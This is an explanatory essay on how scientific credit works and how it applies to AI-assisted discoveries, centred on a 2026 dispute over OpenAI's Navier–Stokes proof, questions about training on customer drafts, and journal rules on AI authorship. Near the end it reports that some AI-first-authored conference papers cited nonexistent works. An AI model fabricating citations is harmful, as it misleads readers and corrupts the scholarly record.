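# Who gets credit for discoveries made with AI, and how credit shapes what AI labs do

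## What is scientific credit, and why do people and companies compete for it?

In 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics, and the companies that own them got into public disputes over who deserved credit. *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett, 2026) reported complaints about ten results that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in August. A month later, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) described a dispute over the company's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids that carries a $1 million prize.

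Scientific credit is public recognition that a person or organization made a finding, together with the rewards that follow, such as jobs, money, prizes and reputation. It differs from attribution, which is stating who contributed what to a finding, including the earlier work it builds on. It also differs from priority, which is being first to make a finding public. A research group can have undisputed priority over a theorem and still attribute it badly by leaving out the people whose methods it used.

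### The three jobs of credit

Credit is most familiar as a reward for discovery. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) describe it as the main currency of scientific careers because it builds a reputation, which brings grants, promotion and prizes. Those bring better equipment and more staff, so recognition for one discovery affects who can make later ones.

Credit also assigns responsibility for errors. Readers can see from the names on a paper whom to question when a step looks wrong, who must correct or withdraw the work, and whose reputation will suffer if it proves false. They can provisionally rely on a result they have not checked partly because someone's reputation depends on it.

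Finally, credit is a signal of ability. Universities and funding agencies cannot observe talent directly, so they look at a researcher's past findings. But the signal is noisy. One Nobel laureate in medicine said that when a job candidate has published only with a famous colleague, people ask how much of the work was the candidate's own.

When one scientist works alone, the same person does the reasoning, gains the reputation and answers for the result. When a discovery is made with AI, these roles are split. A model may have produced the reasoning, but it has no career to advance and cannot answer to a journal. The company that owns the model gains the reputation. The user who posed the question may not understand the proof well enough to vouch for it.

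### Why being first matters so much

The priority rule is the custom of giving most or all of the credit for a discovery to whoever made it first. Disputes over who was first are old and often bitter. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz fought over credit for inventing calculus, and in the 1980s Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier fought over credit for discovering HIV until their governments negotiated a settlement.

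In a 1957 paper, "Priorities in Scientific Discovery", the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that quarrels over who made a discovery first come from science as an institution. He rejected vanity as the cause, since many of the people involved were otherwise modest and bystanders with nothing to gain often joined in. Scientists are expected to make original contributions and then give them away. Once a finding is public, anyone may use it, and the only property left to the discoverer is recognition for having found it.

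Merton added that science would suffer if it repeatedly failed to allocate credit justly. Economists found this incomplete because it did not explain how science would suffer. Partha Dasgupta and Paul David offered an explanation in "Toward a New Economics of Science" (1994), and Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues restated it in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (1996).

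Their argument starts from the fact that knowledge is hard to sell. Any number of people can use a theorem without using it up, and a buyer who inspects it before paying already has it. Markets on their own therefore pay for too little basic research, so a public body or a patron has to step in. This funder cannot see how hard scientists work, and if it paid for effort, they could slack and blame bad luck. It has to pay for results, which outsiders can inspect. Paying for second place is also risky, because a team that was far behind could copy the winner's result and claim to have reached it independently. Giving nearly everything to the first team avoids this problem.

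In the economists' account, credit also rewards scientists for disclosing what they find. A scientist can establish priority only by making the finding public, which lets others check it, build on it, and avoid repeating the work.

The rule has drawbacks. On its own, it would leave scientists carrying the whole risk of failure. *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* (David, 2003) explains that academic institutions therefore combine a fixed salary, usually tied to teaching, with a variable reward for results. The rule also encourages people to hide partial results, since a rival might use them to reach the important result first. And it makes scientists care a great deal about being the one to make a discovery, though society benefits whoever makes it.

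### What credit is worth to a scientist

If scientists value credit, they should be willing to give up money for it. Comparing salaries across scientists can't test this, because the most able people tend to get offers with both higher pay and more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern instead compared the multiple job offers that each postdoctoral biologist had received before choosing one. The jobs that allowed more science paid less. This was also true among non-university offers, though the result depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person. In a 1999 version of the study, Stern estimated that firms that let their researchers publish paid about 25 percent less.

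That figure doesn't isolate the value of credit, because a biologist might also accept lower pay for more interesting problems or for a publication record that will raise later earnings. But it suggests that employers, including commercial ones, can offer researchers recognition in place of some salary.

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much a scientist loses by coming second, which until then was known mostly from anecdotes. They studied structural biology, which works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require structural biologists to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps the data hidden until about the date of publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams each deposit the same structure before the other's becomes visible, they must have finished independently.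 The team whose structure is released first wins the race, and the other has been "scooped".

Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. The losing papers were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, but they were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21 percent fewer citations. The loser still received 44 percent of the pair's citations, which is far from winner-takes-all. Most of the citation penalty came from editors, since the gap shrank to 4 percent among papers in the same journal.

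Being on a losing team hurt scientists for longer than it hurt their papers. Their later work drew 20 percent fewer citations, and novices' later work drew 34 percent fewer.

Nobody assigned the winners at random, so better teams might have won more often. Hill and Stein checked for this and found the outcomes highly unpredictable, with low-ranked teams beating high-ranked ones as well as the reverse. The numbers may not apply to other fields. A second measurement of a protein has some value as a replication, and Hill and Stein note that this may earn losing papers more attention than they would get in a theoretical field such as pure mathematics. Credit for theorems could well be split more unequally.

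Scientists themselves expect something much harsher. Hill and Stein put a hypothetical race to 822 structural biologists and compared the answers with the record.

| | Biologists' estimate | Protein Data Bank record |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that a losing paper is still published | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

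Reputation also affects how credit is split. Merton argued this in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton named the pattern after the verse in St Matthew's Gospel in which those who have receive more. It appears when scientists of unequal rank write a paper together and when they make the same discovery separately. One laureate told of a colleague who had an idea first but could find nobody to run the experiment. Others ran it later and won the Nobel Prize, and the colleague became, in the laureate's words, "a footnote". Merton thought the testimony credible because the laureates had benefited from the effect, but interviews cannot show how large the effect is.

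Merton also saw a use in it. Scientists read only a tiny fraction of what their colleagues publish, and a well-known name helps a good idea get noticed. The effect is unfair to individuals, but it may improve communication among scientists.

The protein races show the size of the effect. When a high-reputation laboratory beat a little-known one, it received 65 percent of the pair's citations. When the little-known laboratory won, it received only 46 percent, so the high-reputation one still got more than half. Finishing first raised either laboratory's share by 11 percentage points.

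### How the split drives the race

How credit is divided determines how hard people will compete. The following example uses invented numbers and does not model any real contest.

Two teams compete for credit worth V. The winner takes a share s of it and the loser takes the rest. Each team's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so a team that spends x against a rival's y wins with probability x/(x + y). Whatever happens, a team gets at least the loser's portion, (1 − s)V. The effort goes into winning the difference between the two portions, (2s − 1)V. The team's expected gain is therefore

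(1 − s)V + (2s − 1)V · x/(x + y) − x.

One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by y/(x + y)², and it is worth spending as long as the resulting gain exceeds its cost of 1. The two teams are alike, so in equilibrium they spend the same amount, x = y, and the expression y/(x + y)² becomes 1/(4x). Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

x = (2s − 1)V/4.

If the credit is worth V = 100 and the winner takes all of it, each of the two teams spends 25, so together they use up half its value. If the winner gets 55 and the loser 45, each spends 2.5. An even split would reduce spending to zero, including the effort that produces the discovery.

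Under the formula, the 56/44 split that Hill and Stein measured would lead each team to spend 3. The biologists' more pessimistic guess, that the second team gets 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, implies a split of roughly 71/29, and a team that believed it would spend more than 10. Teams race according to the split they expect. Announcements that make first place look like everything will raise the share they expect the winner to get, and so lead them to spend more.

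Some of the extra effort goes into speed, which can damage the work. In their companion paper on racing, Hill and Stein model a scientist who can either let a project mature and risk losing the race, or publish early at lower quality. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that the most important work will also be the most rushed. Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. They used features visible at the outset, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations each structure would attract. Teams finished structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations more than two months faster than those at the 10th, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

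Controlling for complexity made little difference to the link between a protein's promise and poor quality, which suggests the link doesn't arise just because important proteins are harder to solve. Government-funded consortia provide a better check. They work on the same kinds of protein, but their mission is to cover many structures and they care less about publishing first, and the link was weaker among them. In a survey experiment, researchers from several fields said they would run fewer quality checks on a project when told that competition for it was strong.

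Later teams usually fixed the poor structures, but this generally required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

### Why a company would want credit

The theory so far concerns scientists who live on salaries and reputation. AI labs, the companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, earn money differently. Barba Navaretti and colleagues distinguish two systems for producing knowledge, which they call Science, where people disclose findings and collect credit, and Technology, where people keep findings secret or patent them and collect profits. The systems differ in their rewards, not their subject matter, so the same discovery can belong to either.

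A company's interest in patenting a discovery can conflict with its researchers' interest in publishing it first. In December 1947 researchers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, discovered the point-contact transistor. The company wanted time to understand the device for its patent applications, while two of the inventors, John Bardeen and William Brattain, had an interest in publishing quickly to secure priority. Bell kept the discovery secret for some seven months. Secrecy mattered because, by one estimate, about twenty-five organisations could have built a transistor just from knowing that one was possible. News that a problem has been solved can still spur competitors. OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the great open problems, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim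 has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

Unlike Bell, an AI lab that proves a theorem has no use for the theorem as a product. It sells access to its model, so it can publish the proof without giving up anything it could have sold, and still keep the model and its training secret. Similarly, a firm can sometimes use a patent to advertise convincingly that it has valuable know-how without revealing all of it.

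The credit can then benefit a company in several ways. Customers may infer that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, will also be good at theirs. Researchers may prefer to work where famous results appear, and if they resemble the biologists Stern studied, some will accept lower pay to do so. Investors get evidence of technical strength that is easier to understand than a benchmark score, and officials may listen more closely to a company that has done something the public admires. These benefits don't depend on prize money, and OpenAI said that it did not intend to claim the $1 million for Navier–Stokes. How much these benefits influence the labs' budgets is an empirical question.

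In the economists' bargain, scientists are supposed to receive credit in exchange for disclosing their methods as well as their results. A lab that announces a proof from an internal model, one it uses itself but has not released, meets only part of this bargain because it shares the theorem but not the means of producing it. Outsiders can use the result, but they cannot rerun the system to see how much help it needed. David observes that scientists trust results less when the method is hidden, and see them as closer to a magic trick.

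### What a computer-checked proof settles

Mathematics has a partial remedy for hasty work. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean, and a small core program tests whether each step follows from earlier steps and the accepted axioms. If the check succeeds, the formal statement has been proved, whether a person or a machine wrote the argument. This removes much of the worry about logical errors, but it doesn't make a proof readable. The mathematicians on the other side of the Navier–Stokes dispute had a Lean-checked proof in August and still struggled to turn it into papers that people could follow.

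The check does not show whether the theorem in the file is the one announced. If someone means to prove a fact about all fluid flows of a certain kind but mistakenly defines that kind so that no flow qualifies, the proof will pass without establishing anything about fluids. Smaller mismatches are also possible. For instance, Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula may not mean quite what a reader expects. Someone who knows the field has to read the definitions and compare them with the claim.

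Checking a proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. A proof passes whether the model found the decisive step unaided, took it from a published paper, or received it in a prompt from a mathematician who had spent years on the problem. The source matters for fair attribution among university scientists, and for an AI lab it also affects the theorem's value as advertising, because customers and investors are trying to judge what the model can do without such help.

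## Who deserves credit when an AI completes what people began?

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, and a public dispute over where its ideas came from began the same day. The company's agents, copies of an AI model that use tools to work through a task in many steps, had found the proof in 88 hours. The proof completed a line of work that two mathematicians in Spain had pursued for years. Two other mathematicians had been extending that work with commercial AI tools, including OpenAI's, and wanted to know whether their unpublished drafts had reached OpenAI's model.

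### What the problem asks and what OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a moving fluid. In units that make density and viscosity equal to 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f and ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and p is its pressure. The first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. Δu represents the effect of viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed, and f is any force from outside, such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup or a singularity. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would show that the equations do not always describe real fluids.

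Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. It contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. Statements A and B are that solutions always stay smooth when there is no outside force, A in infinite space and B in a space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D are that solutions can break down in those two settings. They allow a smooth outside force, so anyone looking for a breakdown could choose a force to cause it.

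OpenAI's agents proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem. The company's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describes the flow as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, speeding up while its total energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest, and a force sets it moving.

Most of the difficulty is in keeping that force smooth. It is easy to write down a flow that reaches infinite speed, put it into the equation, and define f as whatever is left over. Normally f then becomes infinite too, which amounts to building the blowup into the force. A proof of C needs a flow whose acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms grow without limit but cancel closely enough to leave a smooth force.

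*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, by Lei and Ren (2026), two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, explains how the proof does this. The proof starts from a swirling flow that nearly solves the equations but leaves an error, a stress that becomes infinite at the moment of blowup. It then adds small, rapidly oscillating pulses, and the momentum they carry, averaged over many oscillations, cancels the stress. Repeated corrections turn the remaining error into a smooth force. Lei and Ren wrote the account to make OpenAI's proof readable and claimed "no original mathematical contribution". In November, their *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) shortened the construction and showed that the force can be as weak as one likes if the fluid is already moving at the start.

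Many experts, however, had the version without a force in mind. "The Clay problem is settled," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026), but he added that the most important question about the equations was still open. Nine days after the announcement, three other mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method can never produce a blowup without a force. Diego Córdoba, one of the two mathematicians in Spain, defended the forced version, arguing that every known fluid is under some outside force.

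Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, fell out with OpenAI in September. On 20 November they posted a 79-page paper on blowup in the unforced version. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, they had not yet released the numerical calculation on which the paper depends.

### The chain of contributions

For most of the past decade, mathematicians looked for blowups by simulating a promising flow on a computer and then proving that a true solution lay close to the simulation. Luis Martínez-Zoroa used a different method in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the method as an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved solution, that together contain the singularity. By 2023 the two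 had used it on a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. But combining the layers made the outside force rough, and the official problem requires a smooth one.

Terence Tao (2026), a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained that each new layer is a small, localized ripple. The slower flow beneath amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, just as the next one appears.

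Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this method about a year before the dispute. They worked with Claude, Anthropic's model, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations. A week later they had checked the proof in Lean. They also proved blowups for two related systems, including the equations for flow through a porous material. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu open the abstract of the porous-material paper by crediting the techniques of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

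OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, using an internal model that had been in training since 28 August. Staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, they gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and proved that a blowup can occur with no external force. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

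The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, and GPT-6 Astra, the company's released model, needed another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who dealt with Buckmaster, put the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, priced the 300 billion tokens of the whole effort at $15 million at Astra's public rates. The Navier–Stokes share would then be $6.5 million, which fits Bubeck's estimate.

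How much the last step owed to the earlier ones depends on how similar the proofs are. OpenAI said that its proofs and the pair's "differ significantly", and its Euler theorem is a different one. Bubeck acknowledged at a press briefing that the Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method to theirs, according to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a collection of posts by the people involved. Alpöge, after a first look, thought it was closer to another Euler proof that the pair had not published. According to descriptions by Tao and by Lei and Ren, OpenAI's construction and the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa method both add fast ripples to a slow flow in repeated steps. In the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa method the ripples barely affect the slow flow, whereas OpenAI's proof depends on a new mechanism, the ripples' averaged push against the slow flow.

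### The rumour that started OpenAI's effort

Neither side disputes that a rumour prompted the run. OpenAI said it heard on 1 September that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved and realized only later that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that there had been rumours online about Anthropic's models and "we were curious if ours could do it too".

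The rumour was wrong. In one version, a post with 3.4 million views, Claude had solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge had in fact solved the Euler problem with a force, which is a major result but a different one. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research organization Epoch AI, traced every version of the rumour to an OpenAI employee.

It is less clear how much OpenAI staff had heard. Hearing only that a problem had been solved would have shown them that it was worth trying, while hearing how would also have given them part of the pair's unpublished work. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI had its AI follow a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work", though he called it unfair to suggest that the company had trained on the pair's chats. OpenAI's account gives an innocent explanation for the choice of the forced version,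 which is that staff tried all four statements, and C and D allow a force. The original prompts and their dates would show whether anyone added a hint.

The news alone hurt the people it concerned. Buckmaster had wanted to spend weeks making the proofs readable, but the pair released them hours before OpenAI's announcement, and Buckmaster apologized for an Euler paper that "can only be described as AI slop". Willison compared the situation to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw is now enough for someone to send agents looking for it.

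### The offers about authorship

OpenAI contacted the pair on 6 September, after its proof had passed the Lean check. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge, described in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, was generous. He wrote that a model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input" and that "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan". OpenAI still believed the rumour that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes first, so it proposed a joint announcement recognizing their priority.

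Bubeck learned in two calls that day that they had not, and the two sides had to find another arrangement. Buckmaster later wrote that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" because Alpöge worked at Anthropic.

Bubeck replied publicly on 8 September that he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge as an author of Alpöge's own work. By his account, they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and he said "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee" because he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to author OpenAI's work. Another idea was to lend Buckmaster and Alpöge OpenAI's internal model so that they could try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but he did not know how to do that with someone from Anthropic. He added that the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models for their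 Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster had described the collaboration as personal, with neither employer involved.

Altman backed Bubeck within half an hour, writing that everyone on the team had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout". He said OpenAI had offered to let the pair announce first, to suggest that they receive the prize, and to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewrite.

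The calls ended badly. Bubeck says he faced "a litany of slander" and a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press if OpenAI announced its result. He says he then asked why anyone would risk a career over the accusations. Buckmaster took the question as a threat. Bubeck wrote that he had retracted the remark at once, and apologized for an "extremely poor choice of words". He also complained that Alpöge refused to join any meeting, which left him feeling that he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy. TNW notes that no one has independently tested either account.

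The accounts agree about authorship more than their tone suggests. In both, a paper on OpenAI's proof would have carried Buckmaster's name and left out Alpöge's, and authorship was something to bargain over. They differ on Bubeck's motive and on how hard he pressed. Buckmaster had not found the Navier–Stokes proof, and had not seen it when he turned the offer down, so putting his name at the top of the paper would have been poor attribution even if the offer was meant generously.

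### Could the drafts have reached the model?

The pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether the new model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and when he asked again about training, he got no answer.

These are separate questions, because an agent could look up a user's files while working on a problem, or a model could have been trained on them earlier. OpenAI firmly denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before its release. Noam Brown, a researcher there, added that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. As for training, the company wrote on 8 September that although it was unlikely, it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. De-identifying data removes names and account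 details, but would leave a mathematical argument intact.

Buckmaster pointed out that the pair had their Euler result on 15 August and that the internal model's training was under way from 28 August. "Is it ethical to use customer's data to try to scoop their customer?" he asked. The dates show that the sessions were early enough to be used in the training run, but not that OpenAI used them.

The next evening OpenAI took a much stronger position. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes its statement to the *New York Times*, which said "categorically" that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system, including through training. Those two months include the August breakthrough, but the project had lasted about a year, and the sentence does not mention Alpöge's sessions.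 A company could reasonably become more certain within a day by checking its records, but outsiders would need to see those records to judge whether that happened.

Popular AI (2026) observed in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that there is no evidence proving the model was trained on the private drafts. Alpöge's remark about the unpublished Euler proof is suggestive, but two groups working from the same published papers could arrive at similar arguments. The agents' own Euler blowup without a force counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, because it shows that the system could do original work on a theorem the pair had not published.

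The dispute matters beyond fluid dynamics. For Mills, the main question is whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools on unpublished discoveries. Willison asked what it means in practice for a lab to use a customer's data "to improve model performance", and whether partly solving a famous problem in ChatGPT might help a later model solve it first for someone else. Users' protection varies by product and plan. The priority rule already gives scientists a reason to hide partial results, but a mathematician who drafts in a lab's tool is showing them to a company that may be working on the same problem.

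### Whom mathematicians credited

Fefferman was thrilled to see the problem solved and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa its heroes. Buckmaster had also credited them with the basic idea and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves", and was happy for Buckmaster.

In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), published two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society called the result a milestone and joined "in admiration and celebration". It also noted that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one from Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI's paper cites. The society considered questions of authorship and credit unresolved, and called the use of a model that outsiders cannot access "a major problem" for open science.

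OpenAI's paper cited its predecessors, but the public announcement, which far more people read, congratulated Buckmaster and Alpöge without naming Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. An anonymous Belgian researcher, in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), also objected to the paper's title page. It lists "OpenAI" as the only author, so readers cannot tell which parts came from the earlier strategy, the company's staff or the agents.

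### What a fair division would need

Assigning credit first requires a log of what people told the agents and when. OpenAI said it had offered to show the pair all its prompts, which is more than most laboratories show a rival, but a private offer does not inform anyone else. A public log would help others check Bubeck's claim of "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. Bubeck says his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics. That may be so, but staff chose the problems, divided the agents among the four statements, decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and spread ideas between groups. In a university laboratory, choices like these earn a senior scientist authorship.

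A log would also show which papers the agents opened. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have consulted the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa directly.

The second requirement is a record of which documents went into which training run. An auditor could then settle the Codex question by searching the record for the pair's sessions. If the sessions are absent, the model cannot have learned from them.

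Even with complete records, someone would have to decide how much each contribution counts. Economists have a standard tool for this, the Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time. Each receives whatever their arrival adds to what the earlier arrivals could achieve. Since that amount depends on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. For contributor i among n contributors it is

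φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and v gives the worth of what a group can achieve together.

Suppose a proof is worth 1 and needs both a method and an AI model. If the method comes first, the model completes the proof and gets 1. If the model comes first, the method gets 1. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 1/2.

Now suppose that either of two models, A and B, could have finished the proof. There are six orders.

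| Order of arrival | Arrival that completes the proof |
|---|---|
| Method, A, B | A |
| Method, B, A | B |
| A, method, B | Method |
| A, B, method | Method |
| B, method, A | Method |
| B, A, method | Method |

The method gets 4/6, or 2/3, of the credit, and each model gets 1/6. With n interchangeable models, the method gets credit in every ordering except those where it comes first, so its share is n/(n + 1). With nine capable models, the method would get 9/10 and each model 1/90. As more labs build models that could finish the same job, the measure gives more of the credit to whoever supplied the method.

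This supports Fefferman's view if other systems could have finished the proof, and there is some reason to think so. Tao saw no obstacle in principle to the pair's method reaching Navier–Stokes, and the pair believed they already had a blowup for a somewhat easier version of the equations. Alex Gerko, who funds a prize for mathematical AI, argued that the result was only a few months away on an ordinary budget. If that is right, the main effect of OpenAI's spending was that the theorem was proved sooner.

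The measure has serious faults as a rule for credit. Its answer depends on who counts as a contributor. If we count the method as two indispensable ideas from different people, each share in the first example becomes 1/3, so the model's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the proof is the same. Model B also gets 1/6 for work it could have done but didn't. We could leave B out because it was never used, but then A's share returns to 1/2 and no longer reflects how replaceable A was.

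It also doesn't distinguish causing a result from achieving it. OpenAI started when it did because of a false rumour. If the thing of value is the proof's arrival in September, whoever spread the rumour was as necessary as the method and the model, and would get an equal share of the credit.

There is also no agreed figure for v. The proof settles the question for the Clay Institute's purposes, while Silvestre thinks the main problem remains. Tao proposed that AI companies compete to announce new mathematical insights instead of solutions, which would give a readable idea more value than a correct proof that few people understand. The Shapley value divides a reward but does not identify anyone who will answer for a mistake.

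### Tracing a model's output to its training data

The hardest thing to find out is what the model could have done without the method. Removing the published papers from the agents' stored copy of the internet would not be enough, because the model may have learned them in training. The direct test is to train the model again without those papers and repeat the run. That would require a second training run, plus several million dollars of computing for each attempt, and one failure would prove little because the agents might have succeeded on another try.

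Researchers have developed less demanding methods, and the simplest is to search for copied text. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released OLMoTrace, which searches the training data of the institute's open models for word-for-word matches with an answer. It can do this because the institute publishes that data. A match shows that the words were available to the model, though it may have produced them for other reasons. The search misses ideas rewritten in new notation, which is how mathematicians usually borrow them.

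Influence functions can catch some of these cases. They estimate how a model's answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In the larger models, the most influential documents tended to share a theme with the answer, while in the smaller ones they more often shared only its wording. That is encouraging for tracing ideas, but the calculation is approximate and takes a lot of computation. It also requires the model and its training data, which only the lab has if the model is internal. A high score means that a document pushed the model towards an answer, but the model might have reached the same answer without it.

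So these methods cannot yet show that a particular set of drafts supplied the decisive idea in a proof that thousands of agents built over several days. But they can produce leads, such as a list of papers a lab should read and consider citing.

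## Can an AI system be an author?

The leading journals would not accept OpenAI's agents as authors even if a complete log showed that the agents did nearly all the work on Navier–Stokes. Publishers took this position in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, when several papers had already listed the chatbot as a co-author.

### What authorship requires

The most widely used definition comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, known as ICMJE. In *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the committee sets four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

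1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version to be published;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means ensuring that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

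A model that finds a proof and writes it up plausibly meets the first two ICMJE criteria for authorship. It is doubtful that a model can meet the third, approving the final version, since it will approve almost any text if a user asks it to. It cannot meet the fourth, accountability for the work. ICMJE bars chatbots from being listed as authors because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality ...".

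The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, gives a second reason. An AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's statement for its own publications, according to its page *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

*Science* went further than the others and banned all AI-generated text, but dropped the ban within the year. arXiv, a server where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before journals review them, has never banned AI text. It holds everyone who signs a paper responsible for all of its contents, however they were produced.

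| Body | When it ruled out AI authors | What authors must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | January 2023 | Use of a language model, normally in the methods section; copy-editing is exempt |
| *Science* | January 2023; allowed AI-generated text from November 2023 | The tool, its version and the full prompt, in the methods section, with a note in the cover letter and acknowledgements |
| arXiv | January 2023 | Significant use of AI tools |
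| COPE | February 2023 | Which tool the authors used and how, in the methods section |
| ICMJE | May 2023 | Any use, in the cover letter and the paper; writing help goes in the acknowledgements, and analysis or figures in the methods |

In January, ICMJE (2026) added a separate section on AI in publishing. The Leiden Declaration, one of the sets of rules scientists have proposed for AI results, also requires authors to be human, and US patent law requires a human inventor.

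These rules establish who is responsible for a paper, but they are a poor guide to who did the work. A mathematician who got the central idea from a model and one who used a model to tidy the references can both comply by disclosing this in a sentence or two, and both are listed as full authors.

### Experiments with AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference that James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues held in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring that the first author of every paper be an AI system and allowing people only as co-authors. Teams filled in a checklist showing how much of each stage the AI had done. Three language models reviewed the papers, and human experts then assessed the best-rated ones. The organizers received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48.

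The checklists showed that people did more of the early work, such as choosing a hypothesis, while AI did most of the analysis and writing. Some submissions cited papers that do not exist. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, thought the papers she read were technically valid but neither interesting nor important.

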